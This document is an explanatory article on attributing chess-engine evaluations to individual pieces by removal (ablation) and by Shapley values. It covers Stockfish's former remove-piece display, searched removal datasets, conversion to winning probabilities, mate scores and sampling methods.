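# Explaining Board-Game Evaluations by Removing Pieces

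## What does removing a piece tell us about an evaluation?

Programs that play chess, Go or similar games judge a position with a number, called the position evaluation, that shows which side stands better and by how much. Chess players see these evaluations constantly, beside online broadcasts and in the analysis of their own games, but the number comes with no explanation. If an engine gives White +1.2, the cause may be an extra pawn or a knight that Black cannot dislodge, and the number is the same either way. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, calls such scores "precise yet opaque".

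One simple remedy is to take a piece off the board, evaluate the position again, and credit the piece with the difference. In computer science, changing an input to see how the output changes is called perturbation, and doing so by removing something is called ablation. Most work on ablating pieces concerns chess, but some concerns Go and Breakthrough, a small game in which two players race their pawns to the far side of the board.

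### Pawns and probabilities

Chess engines have long scored positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. By the usual convention, a positive score favours White and a negative one favours Black, so +200 means White has an advantage equivalent to roughly two extra pawns (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, *PAWN*, 2026). The unit is easy to grasp because human players count material in the same way, but it is a poor measure of advantage. A developer of the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero objected in LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) that its steps are unequal: a player one pawn down can usually hold the game, a player two pawns down has mostly lost it, and being eleven pawns down is no different from being ten down.

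The alternative is to score a position by how the game is likely to end. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, used the expected outcome, with a draw counting as half a win, and Leela at first did the same. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted win, draw and loss separately. A sample line of engine output in the LCZero post gives 39.5% for a win, 32.4% for a draw and 28.1% for a loss. The expected score is then 0.395 + 0.324/2 = 0.557, and the same line reports 33 centipawns.

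An expected score combines the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss into one number, so a position where both sides have good winning chances can have the same score as a dead draw. In game 53 of a championship final between engines, which ended in a draw, Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, showed 0.0 from move 22 onward. But Leela's draw probability stayed below one half until move 50, with solid winning chances for both sides. In game 71, also a draw, Leela's network predicted a dead draw from early on. Removing a piece could turn a position like the one in game 53 into one like that in game 71 without changing the expected score.

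Stockfish still gives its scores in centipawns, but now ties them to the chance of winning. According to the Stockfish FAQ, an advantage of 1.00 (100 centipawns) now means a 50% chance of winning rather than an extra pawn. The developers calibrated this on games between equally strong copies of the engine. A score of 0.00 means equal chances of winning and losing, and an almost certain draw. So if removing a piece lowers a recent Stockfish's score by 100 centipawns, it doesn't follow that the piece is worth a pawn.

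### Static evaluation and search

A static evaluation scores the position as it stands, "without looking ahead", in the words of *Giraffe* (2015), an account of a chess engine with a learned evaluation. For decades programmers wrote the scoring formula by hand. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, sets out Stockfish's old formula as a weighted sum:

f(s) = Σ wᵢ cᵢ(s)

Here s is the position, each cᵢ measures one concept, such as mobility or king safety, and wᵢ is that concept's weight. Anyone could print the terms and see why the total was high, but a neural network used in place of the formula doesn't have a list of terms like this to print.

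Search looks ahead through moves and replies before producing a number. In its simplest form, minimax, the program tries every available move, every reply, and so on to a fixed depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one side). It gives each final position a static evaluation, then works backward, assuming that White always chooses the highest score and Black the lowest. The resulting line of play is the principal variation, and the static score at its end becomes the evaluation of the starting position. No engine can search every move to any great depth, so Stockfish discards most branches. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per ply, out of the twenty to forty that a position usually allows.

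Removing a piece can affect static and searched evaluations differently. If White's queen is under attack and cannot be saved, and Black is to move, a simple static evaluation still counts the queen, so deleting it lowers White's score sharply. A searched evaluation already accounts for the capture, so deleting the queen may change it very little.

### Two kinds of evaluator

Stockfish uses a small neural network inside a very large search. Its developers added the network, an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network assigns a value to a position, and alpha-beta search uses that value to find the best move. Alpha-beta search is a version of minimax that skips branches that cannot affect the result. One evaluation takes less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor, and Stockfish 18 can search over 500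 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware. The network outputs only a value, so any preference among moves has to come from the search.

AlphaZero-style systems search fewer positions than Stockfish and use more computation on each. Pálsson's comparison gives about 20,000 positions per move for AlphaZero and 20 million for Stockfish. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent architecture of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. It takes the 64 squares as its units of input and normally receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one. Its value head predicts win, draw and loss, and its policy head gives a probability for each move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how Monte Carlo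 tree search combines these outputs. The policy steers the search toward promising moves, the value head scores the positions it reaches, and the engine plays the most visited move. The new architecture added over 100 points to Leela's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, and brought it tournament victories over Stockfish, though most people still consider Stockfish the stronger engine.

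Leela is useful for removing pieces because one pass through its value head gives a serious evaluation without any search. It is only a partly independent check on Stockfish, because the developers of Stockfish 19, the newest release, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had rescored. If the two engines agree about a piece, some of that agreement may come from the Leela scores in Stockfish's training data.

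### The removal effect

The removal effect of a piece is the evaluation of the position minus the evaluation of the same position without that piece. Tang and colleagues write it as

v(x) = E(P) − E(P \ x)

where P is the position, x is any piece except a king, E is the evaluation, and P \ x is the position with x gone and its square empty. In the simplest version everything else stays as it was, including whose turn it is.

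Suppose an engine gives a position +40 centipawns, a slight edge for White. If we remove a white knight, the score falls to −290, so the knight's removal effect is 40 − (−290) = +330. If we put the knight back and remove a black rook instead, the score rises to +560, so the rook's effect is 40 − 560 = −520. The rook's effect is negative because it pulls the evaluation toward Black, as a black rook should. A piece is harmful to its own side when its effect has the wrong sign for its colour. For example, if removing a white pawn raised the score from +40 to +90, the pawn's effect would be −50, perhaps because it blocked White's attack.

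All of this assumes that E always gives the score from White's point of view. Many evaluators instead score from the point of view of the player to move, and if that were Black, every sign in the example would flip.

A piece's removal effect is specific to one position, whereas the values that beginners learn (three pawns for a bishop, five for a rook) are averages over all positions. Tang and colleagues trained a network to predict removal effects that they had computed with Stockfish 17, and they show its output for two positions with a black bishop on g7. In one, white pawns on d4, e5 and f4 shut the bishop in, and the network predicts −453 centipawns. In the other, the bishop has an open diagonal and is part of an attack on c3, and the prediction is −950. A simpler network, given only the piece's type, colour and square, predicted −539 for both. Even the shut-in bishop's predicted effect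 is well over 300 centipawns in size, the value beginners learn, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

If an evaluation were simply a sum of values, one for each piece, then v(x) would equal the value of x, and the removal effects would add up to the whole evaluation. But pieces defend, block and attack one another, so neither is true in general. One way to address this is to use Shapley values, which average a piece's contribution over many partly emptied boards.

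### Where the idea comes from

Spinnato traces through the teaching literature how chess players did something like this in their heads before anyone automated it. José Raúl Capablanca, world champion in the 1920s, recommended simplifying a position to bring out features that might decide the endgame, such as a majority of pawns on one side of the board. Later authors, among them Mark Dvoretsky and Jesús de la Villa, encouraged players to remove pieces mentally and ask what then mattered in the position. Capablanca's simplification is more a precursor of the method than an example of it, because it involves real exchanges, in which both sides lose material.

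The mechanical version comes from image recognition. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how far a network's probability for the correct label fell at each position. Where it fell furthest, the network depended on what the square covered. Researchers call this technique occlusion. Pálsson describes the general form, which is to set parts of the input to zero and measure how the output changes, and notes that it is easy to implement and works on any model. Applied to a game, it produces a saliency map, a picture of the board with each piece or square coloured by its importance. Pálsson gives one for Breakthrough.

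The analogy between photographs and boards is imperfect because removing a piece creates a new position. A grey square over a dog's head only hides the head, but removing a knight changes the legal moves and possibly the winner.

### Three questions

People can therefore use the same subtraction to answer quite different questions. One is what the piece is worth in the game, meaning whether White would do better or worse without the knight if both sides played well. Another is how far this particular network's output depends on the knight. A third is why the engine chose a move, and whether the knight had anything to do with it.

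Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, draw a similar division for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by acting and receiving rewards. They separate an agent's outcomes, predictions and behaviour, and argue that earlier work often blurred the three and so produced explanations that were ambiguous, misleading or wrong. In a conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), they had already shown that attributions computed on a value function explain its predictions but not how the agent performs or acts. They ask what happens when a feature of the situation is unknown, whereas taking a knight off the board changes the situation itself, but the same warning applies to piece removal.

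How much an evaluator relies on a piece can differ from what the piece is worth, as a well-known endgame shows. White has a king, a pawn on the a-file and a dark-squared bishop; Black has only a king, on a8. The game is a draw because the bishop can never drive the king from that light-coloured corner, and it is also a draw without the bishop. An evaluator that only counted material would score the position +400 with the bishop and +100 without it. The removal effect of +300 would correctly measure the evaluator's reliance on the bishop, even though the bishop adds nothing to the result. A better evaluator would give a removal effect closer to the bishop's actual worth, provided that it judges both boards well.

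A piece's effect on the evaluation may not explain why the engine chose a move. White's queen usually has one of the largest removal effects on the board, but removing it hurts White's prospects about equally after nearly every move, so this effect cannot explain why the engine preferred a rook check to a quiet pawn move. Spinnato therefore distinguishes breaking down an evaluation from explaining why a program selected a move, which is the purpose of SARFA, an earlier perturbation method.

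Evaluation and choice can conflict even inside one network. Sandmann and colleagues studied what they call forgotten puzzles, in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the winning move but the final policy output favours another. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head gave a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after the policy's move. Removal effects computed from the value head would therefore not explain the policy's mistake. These positions are unusual, since 87.3% of them involve a sacrifice, and the mistake occurs when the policy network is used without search. In actual play, the tree search uses both outputs, and a high enough value can lead it to explore a move to which the policy gave little weight.

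## How is the effect of removing one piece calculated?

From 2021 to 2026, Stockfish users could see the effect of removing each piece in a position by typing "eval", a command that prints the details of a static evaluation for developers. In June 2021, Tomasz Sobczyk added a picture of the board with an estimated value under each piece. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), a page on a site that tests each development version of Stockfish, records the change and describes the method as "remove-piece, evaluate, put-piece".

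The current code no longer prints these values, because a change on 19 April 2026 removed them from the command without affecting how the engine plays (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510*, 2026). Stockfish 19 therefore lacks the display, and Stockfish 18 is the last major release that has it.

### Stockfish's calculation

A copy of Stockfish's source code from shortly before the deletion contains the whole calculation in a short loop. The program first runs the network on the position and expresses the result from White's point of view. Then, for each piece other than a king, it removes the piece, runs the network again, subtracts the new score from the original one and puts the piece back. The player to move stays the same. A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so it needs at most 31 evaluations.

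The loop uses the network's raw output, which differs slightly from the static evaluation that the engine uses in play. Stockfish's evaluation code from 2025 scales this output up slightly with the amount of material on the board, and shrinks it as moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Removing a queen would also change the material scaling, but the display did not include this effect.

Sobczyk's sample position has equal pieces on both sides, with six pawns for Black against five for White. White's king is on h1, Black's is on g8, and Black is to move. The network scored the position +1.54 for White, in pawns, and the display gave these values:

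| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | d8 +12.4 | g6 −5.04 |
| Rooks | b1 +4.81, g2 +6.03 | b7 −3.89, h5 −4.02 |
| Bishops | e2 +4.54, e3 +4.79 | e8 −1.62, g7 −3.32 |
| Knight | b6 +3.71 | d6 −4.82 |
| Pawns | a5 +1.16, d5 +0.55, e4 +2.33, f3 +1.54, g5 +0.50 | a6 −1.81, b5 −0.91, e5 +0.12, e7 −0.84, f7 −1.19, h4 +1.17 |

White's queen has more than twice the effect of Black's. Without White's queen, the score would fall from +1.54 to about −10.9; without Black's, it would rise to +6.58. Two black pawns have the wrong sign for their colour, meaning that removing either one improves the score for Black. The pawn on h4 has an effect of +1.17, probably because it stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king. However, removing it leaves White in check with Black to move, an illegal position that the loop did not filter out.

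The 23 values add up to about +16.2, more than ten times the score of +1.54. The display is therefore not a breakdown of the evaluation, even though its layout makes it look like one.

### Why the static calculation is cheap

The loop is fast because of how Stockfish's network encodes the board. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, a post on the mathematics blog cp4space, describes an early version. Each input is either on or off and represents a combination such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on e5". Each king has its own set of 41,024 inputs, and every piece other than a king turns on exactly one input in each set.

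Each input has its own column of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the columns for the pieces on the board. For one king's point of view, the result is

h = b + Σ w_y

where b is a fixed starting vector, w_y is the column for piece y, and the sum runs over all the pieces except the kings. Removing piece x then gives

h′ = h − w_x

This takes 256 subtractions for each king's point of view. About 10.5 million of the network's weights are in the first layer and only about 17,500 are in the later layers, so little computation remains after the subtraction. Stockfish relies on the same shortcut in ordinary play. A simple move subtracts one column and adds another, and a capture subtracts one more. The display's loop was less efficient because it reset the stored sums before every evaluation, but this makes no noticeable difference over 31 evaluations.

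Kings need separate treatment because of how the network works, not because of the rules of chess. Every column depends on the king's position, so moving a king replaces all the columns in that king's set, and removing it would leave no way to determine which columns to add.

The program subtracts a fixed column, but the effect on the score also depends on the other pieces, because the network clamps each of the 256 sums to the range from 0 to 127 before passing them to the later layers. Suppose a knight contributes 20 to one of these sums. If the sum is 100, removing the knight lowers it to 80, and the later layers receive a different number. If the sum is 160, removing the knight lowers it to 140, but both values are clamped to 127, so the later layers receive the same number. The later layers add further interactions of this kind between the pieces.

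Newer networks also have inputs for pairs of pieces. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), the developers added inputs for pairs in which the first piece attacks the square the second stands on. Removing a piece from such a network switches off every pair that included it and may switch on others. For example, if White has a rook on a1 and a pawn on a2, and Black has a pawn on a7 with nothing in between, removing the a2 pawn lets the rook attack the a7 pawn, which creates a new pair. The first layer is still a sum, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026) describes as a single running total for each side, but removing a piece now changes more of that sum than the piece's own column. According to Stockfish's notes on version 19, the latest network also has inputs for pairs of pawns.

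### Searching after each removal

A static removal effect measures how removing a piece changes the rough estimate that Stockfish uses at the ends of the lines it searches. Measuring the change in Stockfish's evaluation after search requires searching the position both with and without the piece.

LiChess Tools, a browser extension for the free chess site Lichess, has a command called "/piecevalue" that removes each piece in turn and has Stockfish 16.1 search the resulting position, by default to a depth of 20 plies. Its developer describes the command in the Lichess post *The REAL value of chess pieces*. In one position from the post, a black rook on f8 has a value of zero because White captures it in every sensible line. In the same position, a white pawn has a negative value. With the pawn on the board, White is ten pawns ahead, and without it, best play leads to a draw. A static evaluation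 doesn't calculate captures, so it can get such cases right only if the network has learned to recognise them.

When the evaluation comes from a search, the effect of removing a piece also includes whatever the opponent gains from the removal. Suppose a black rook attacks a white knight, and a white pawn is the knight's only defender. If Black is to move, removing the pawn lets the rook take the knight without being recaptured, so the pawn's effect is roughly the value of a pawn plus a knight. If White is to move, the knight can escape, and the effect is closer to the value of a pawn alone.

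Checks cause a similar difference. In Sobczyk's sample position, removing Black's bishop from e8 opens a line from White's queen to Black's king. Black is then in check, so a search would begin with the possible responses. The display ran the network without searching and gave the bishop a value of −1.62. The 2025 version of the same command gives no evaluation for a position that starts in check.

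The engine needs comparable search time for both boards. Spinnato let Stockfish 17.1 search the original position for 5 seconds and each altered one for 0.1 seconds. In a plain removal calculation, this imbalance could distort every result. If the long search finds a tactic that raises the original score from +100 to +300, and the short searches all miss it, every removal effect comes out 200 centipawns too high. Searching both boards to the same depth, as LiChess Tools does, reduces this risk.

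### Twelve million removals

Tang and colleagues have applied the searched calculation on the largest scale so far. They built two datasets using Stockfish 17 searches to depth 20. One contains 11,673,269 removal effects from 549,410 positions in games by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, at every speed from one-minute chess to classical games lasting hours. The other contains 12,263,049 effects from 533,540 positions in classical games that grandmasters played in 2023. About 1% of removals gave no value, either because the resulting position was illegal or because Stockfish's results vary when it searches on several processor threads.

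A position in these datasets has more than twenty removable pieces on average, and each needs its own search. Tang and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict the removal effects directly. The simpler networks received only the piece's type, colour and square. The others also received a description of the whole board in 512 numbers, produced by a separate network trained to compress the arrangement of pieces and reconstruct it from those numbers. The researchers tested accuracy on games kept out of training, using the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted effect and the one from Stockfish.

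| Dataset | Error without the board | Error with the board | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical games | 77.99 centipawns | 65.45 centipawns | 16.08% |
| Carlsen's games | 83.19 centipawns | 72.67 centipawns | 12.65% |

The three simpler networks differed by less than one centipawn on each dataset, although one had an extra layer and another had extra inputs derived from the piece's square. None of them had information about the other pieces, and adding it helped. In a position from the 2023 Russian Championship, the best network gives a white knight on d6 a value of 703 centipawns, because it takes part in an attack on the king, and gives Black's poorly placed knight on g6 only −355. In an opening position, it gives White's a2 and h2 pawns much lower values than the other white pawns. Tang and colleagues point out that removing either one opens a file for the rook behind it, which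 makes up for part of the loss.

The reduction of 12 to 16% probably understates how much a piece's effect depends on its surroundings. The compressed description omits whose turn it is, which can decide whether an undefended piece survives, and a network that learns to reconstruct a board may not keep the details that matter for evaluation. However, 6 to 8% of the test positions, mostly from common openings, also occurred in training, which may make the fuller networks look slightly better than they are.

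An error of 65 centipawns is still large for a pawn, since the median effect of a white pawn in the classical dataset is 147 centipawns. Pawns account for 59% of the values in that dataset. The same error would matter much less for a white knight, whose median effect is 507 centipawns. The predictions may be good enough to show which pieces stand out in a position, but they could easily rank two pawns with similar predicted values in the wrong order.

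The medians also give an average value for each type of piece, in units of a pawn. Tang and colleagues compare them with values that the grandmaster Larry Kaufman proposed and with others that DeepMind derived from AlphaZero:

| | Removal effects | Kaufman | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3.29 | 3.25 | 3.05 |
| Bishop | 3.54 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| Rook | 3.77 | 5 | 5.63 |
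| Queen | 5.14 | 9.75 | 9.5 |

The values for knights and bishops agree closely, but those for rooks and queens are far too low. Tang and colleagues attribute this to Stockfish's calibration to the chance of winning. Once a player is a knight or a bishop down, the game is mostly lost, and losing more material changes the expected result less and less.

Some levelling off of this kind seems likely, but it is less clear that the calibration causes it. Fixing 100 centipawns at a 50% chance of winning sets the size of the unit, which cancels out when a queen's value is divided by a pawn's. The network's training may be a better explanation. According to Stockfish's notes on version 18, the training data included over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, which outputs probabilities. Training on probabilities does little to teach a network to distinguish one hopeless position from another.

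### From centipawns to winning chances

The unequal steps of the centipawn scale distort removal effects too. Fulvio (2023), in *Calculating accuracy*, a forum post, quotes Lichess's example that losing 300 centipawns in an equal position is a major blunder. Lichess therefore converts a score of s centipawns into a chance of winning with a curve based on real games. Spinnato uses the same curve, in the form

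p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 s))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.50. If removing a white piece lowers the score by 300 centipawns, p falls to about 0.25. If White starts at +900, the same loss lowers the score to +600, and p falls from about 0.965 to 0.90. The removal effect is 300 centipawns in both positions, but measured in winning chances it is about 0.25 in the first and 0.06 in the second.

The curve is steepest at 0 and flattens toward both ends, a property called saturation. Saturation affects the two sides' pieces unequally when one side is winning. Suppose White is at +900, and removing a white rook lowers the score to +300 while removing a black rook raises it to +1500. In centipawns the rooks have equal and opposite effects, +600 and −600. On the probability scale the white rook's effect is about +0.21 and the black rook's about −0.03. A saliency map would colour both rooks equally strongly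 using centipawns, but would leave the black rook almost blank using probabilities.

The conversion preserves the order of the signed effects within a single position, because a higher score always gives a higher p, but it changes their relative sizes. If we start from an even position and convert the median effects for White in the classical dataset, a pawn is worth about 0.13, a rook 0.40 and a queen 0.45. The queen is then worth about 3.4 pawns, even less than the 5.14 that Tang and colleagues found in centipawns.

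p is closer to an expected score than to a chance of winning, though Lichess and Spinnato both call it the latter. The formula gives 0.50 at an engine score of 0, where a draw is nearly certain according to Stockfish's calibration. A removal effect of 0.25 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that White wins 25% fewer games, because White may instead be losing games that would otherwise have been drawn.

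### Forced mates

When a search finds a forced checkmate, the engine reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Programmers replace this with a very large number so that it can be used in the subtraction. *Zugwise* (2026), a study of software that reads handwritten chess scoresheets, scores a mate in n moves as 10,000 − n for the side giving mate and −(10,000 − n) for the side receiving it. The chess programming library python-chess uses the same rule.

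Suppose White is at +150, and removing a white pawn allows Black to force mate in three. The new score is −9,997, so the pawn's removal effect is 10,147 centipawns, or more than a hundred pawns. The pawn is indeed vital, but the size of the effect comes almost entirely from the choice of 10,000 as the base score for mate. With 100,000, the effect would be nearly ten times as large. For this reason, LiChess Tools produces values close to 100 pawns when a piece is all that prevents mate.

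Converting scores to probabilities removes most of the arbitrariness. A score of +150 corresponds to p of about 0.63 and any mate against White to practically 0, so the pawn's effect is about 0.63 whichever constant the programmer chose for mate. Spinnato converts scores before sharing out credit partly because a few arbitrary values in the thousands could otherwise dominate an average.

Mate scores can also make an important piece look worthless. If White can force mate in three, and could still force it in eight without one of the rooks, the rook's effect is 9,997 − 9,992 = 5 centipawns. On the probability scale, it is practically zero. Both figures are right in that White wins either way, but they don't show how the rook contributes to the attack.

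Tang and colleagues' data contain few values of this size. In Carlsen's games, only one queen had a removal effect above 5,000 centipawns, and only 313 knights had one above 1,500. Removing a defender often exposes a king to mate, so scoring mate near 10,000 would probably have produced many more large effects. Nearly all the outliers were pawns with effects above 500 centipawns, which made up about 1.6% of the dataset.

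Stockfish's display avoided the problem because it did not search. A static evaluation cannot prove a forced mate, and the 2025 code also keeps static scores out of the range that the engine reserves for mates. If only a pawn prevented mate in three, the display would have given that pawn a large value only if the network detected the danger from the arrangement of the pieces.

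## How is credit shared among pieces that work together?

The removal effects in Stockfish's sample position add up to about +16.2, but the score is only +1.54. The sum rarely matches the score, because each effect compares the full board with a board missing just one piece. Removing one of two pieces that do the same job changes the score little, while removing one of two pieces that need each other takes away what both contribute.

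Suppose White has two pieces besides the king, A and B, and Black has only a king. On the probability scale, the two kings alone score 0.5 and the full position scores 0.9, so the pieces together gain White 0.4. The removal effects depend on what each piece can do alone:

| On the board with the kings | Either piece is enough | White needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
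| B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose two pieces together raise White's evaluation from 0.5 to 0.9. If either piece alone is enough for the full gain, the pieces are redundant. Each has a removal effect of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the effects account for none of the gain. If White needs both pieces to get any gain, they are complementary. Each has a removal effect of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the effects add up to 0.8, double the gain.

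Pieces can be redundant or complementary in real endgames. White can beat a bare king with two rooks or with just one, whereas a bishop and a knight can force mate together but not separately. Some general systems of piece values allow for complementary pieces. Tang and colleagues report that Larry Kaufman's system considers whether only one side has two bishops.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. To apply it to a chess position, we start with the two kings and add the other pieces one at a time. Each piece gets credit for the change in the evaluation when we add it, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders.

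Two pieces can arrive in only two orders. If either piece alone is enough for the gain of 0.4, whichever arrives first gets 0.4 and the other gets 0. If White needs both, whichever arrives second gets 0.4 and the other gets 0. In both cases, each piece averages 0.2 over the two orders, and the two values add up to the full gain.

The general formula for a piece i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

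Here n is the number of pieces other than kings, and S is a coalition, meaning a set of these pieces that stay on the board when the others are removed. |S| is the number of pieces in S, and v(S) is the evaluation with only those pieces and the kings. The sum runs over every coalition that does not contain i.

The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first is the weight of S, which is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before i. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pieces in S can arrive in |S|! orders and the pieces after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Multiplying these and dividing by the n! possible orders of all the pieces gives the share. With three pieces, i arrives first in two of the six orders, so the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3. The set of both other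 pieces also has a weight of 1/3, and each of them alone has a weight of 1/6.

Only the Shapley value has all four properties that Mitchell and colleagues list. The pieces' values add up to the evaluation of the full position minus that of the kings alone. Two pieces that make the same difference to every coalition get equal credit. A piece that never makes a difference gets zero. If we average the evaluations of two engines, each piece's value is the average of its values under the two.

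In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula from a different list of properties, including one they call consistency. Consistency requires that if an engine changes so that a knight adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the knight's value does not fall. Their paper introduced the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, and the approach that Spinnato later adapted to chess.

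The removal effect also gives equal credit to equal pieces and zero to a piece that never matters, and it satisfies the averaging rule and consistency. The only property it lacks is adding up to the total. The benefit of using Shapley values therefore depends largely on how much we need the numbers to add up.

### Three pieces and eight boards

Spinnato illustrates the calculation with a small position. White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and White is to move. Three pieces besides the kings give eight possible coalitions, which score as follows for White:

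| On the board with the kings | Without the queen | With the queen |
|---|---|---|
| No rooks | 0.500 | 0.017 |
| Rook on e3 | 0.980 | 0.283 |
| Rook on e4 | 0.983 | 0.277 |
| Both rooks | 0.997 | 0.500 |

The rook on e3 adds 0.480 when it joins the kings alone, 0.014 when it joins the other rook, 0.266 when it joins the queen, and 0.223 when it joins both. With the weights for three pieces, its Shapley value is

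0.480/3 + 0.014/6 + 0.266/6 + 0.223/3 ≈ 0.28

The same calculation for the other pieces gives these results:

| | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Rook on e3 | +0.22 | +0.28 |
| Rook on e4 | +0.22 | +0.28 |
| Black queen | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Sum | −0.06 | 0 |

The full position and the bare kings both score 0.5, so there is no net gain to divide among the pieces. The Shapley values correctly sum to zero, but the removal effects sum to −0.06. Multiplying the removal effects by a constant would not fix this unless the constant were zero, which would make every effect zero.

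The two methods differ only slightly here and rank the pieces in the same order. But more than half of the e3 rook's Shapley value (0.16 of 0.28) comes from the board where it stands alone against a bare king. White would win that endgame easily, but the actual position contains a black queen.

Tang and colleagues say they adopt Spinnato's definition of a piece's value, but they calculate removal effects instead of Shapley values. Their millions of values therefore cannot be directly compared with Spinnato's.

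### What the calculation costs

Spinnato's method treats every piece except the kings as a feature, the machine-learning term for one part of the input. The two kings stay on every board and provide the baseline of 0.5, since engines treat bare kings as a draw. Chess therefore has a natural baseline, whereas in most uses of SHAP researchers have to estimate one from data, and their choice affects the results.

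The altered boards keep the original castling rights and player to move, although Spinnato's program changes the player to move on some boards that would otherwise be illegal. Stockfish 17.1 searches each altered board for 0.1 seconds, and the program evaluates at most 10,000 boards per position.

Spinnato searches the original position longer than the altered ones, which could distort every removal effect but affects Shapley values less. An exact Shapley calculation uses the full board's score for a piece only when that piece is added last, which happens in 1/n of the orders, where n is the number of pieces. With 14 pieces, if the longer search raised the original score, each Shapley value would rise by only a fourteenth of that increase.

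An exact calculation needs every coalition. Each piece can be either present or absent, so n pieces give 2ⁿ boards, and every extra piece doubles the work:

| Pieces besides the kings | Boards | Time at 0.1 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | under 1 second |
| 14 | 16,384 | 27 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 3.4 years |

Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces, which took around five minutes to analyze on a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro processor. At the given settings, 10,000 searches of 0.1 seconds each would take nearly 17 minutes, so either the program evaluated far fewer boards than the maximum or many searches ended early.

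Searching takes most of the computing time. At a microsecond per board, Stockfish's network alone could in principle evaluate all the coalitions of 30 pieces in about 18 minutes, but the result would explain only the static evaluation.

### Sampling the orders

The usual way to reduce the computation is to average over a random sample of orders. For each order, the program evaluates the board with only the kings, then adds the other pieces one at a time and evaluates the board again after each. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, one pass gives a contribution for every piece, because the evaluation after one piece is added is also the evaluation before the next. An order of n pieces needs n + 1 evaluations, two of which (the bare kings and the full board) are the same for every order.

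With 30 pieces, 10,000 boards are enough for about 345 orders. The error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. If a piece's contribution typically varied by 0.2 from one order to another, 345 orders would leave an error of about 0.01. An error that size would rarely matter for a queen but could change the ranking of two similar pawns.

The limit of 14 pieces therefore applies to listing every coalition, not to estimating the values. Spinnato warns that on a crowded board the sample may miss important combinations, but a combination that occurs in only one order in a thousand can change a piece's Shapley value by at most 0.001. Even an exact calculation would give that combination little weight, although the position may depend on it.

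Spinnato used SamplingExplainer, from the SHAP software library. It extends an older method that, according to Lundberg and Lee, takes a separate sample for each feature. Sampling separately requires two evaluations per contribution, about twice as many as using a shared order.

Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways to choose better samples. The simplest is to follow each random order with its reverse, so that a piece added early in one is added late in the other. In the example with pieces A and B, one such pair of orders gives the exact answer of 0.2 each. In tests on machine-learning models, more elaborate ways of spreading out the orders gave smaller errors than existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

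### Fitting a linear model instead

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, approximates a complicated model near one input with a simpler one. For a chess position, we would generate many altered boards, evaluate them, and fit a formula of the form

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if piece i is on the board and 0 if it is not. The fitted coefficient φᵢ is the piece's attribution. LIME gives more weight to boards that resemble the original, and it can add a penalty that favours simple formulas.

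The coefficients depend largely on how the boards are weighted. If nearly all the weight goes to the full board and the boards that lack one piece, the formula can match all of those boards exactly, and each coefficient is the removal effect. For A and B, the coefficients are then 0 each if either piece is enough and 0.4 each if White needs both. If we halve a board's weight for every missing piece, they become about 0.13 each and 0.27 each, respectively. These values are closer to the Shapley value of 0.2, but they still do not add up to the gain.

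Lundberg and Lee found the weights that turn this fit into a calculation of Shapley values. A coalition of k pieces out of n gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the full board and for the bare kings, which forces the formula to match both exactly. Otherwise, the most heavily weighted boards are those with nearly all the pieces or hardly any. With 14 pieces, all the boards with one piece have the same total weight as all the boards with 13, and each of these groups has nearly four times the total weight of the boards with seven. LIME's usual weights are highest near the full board and fall steadily as pieces disappear.

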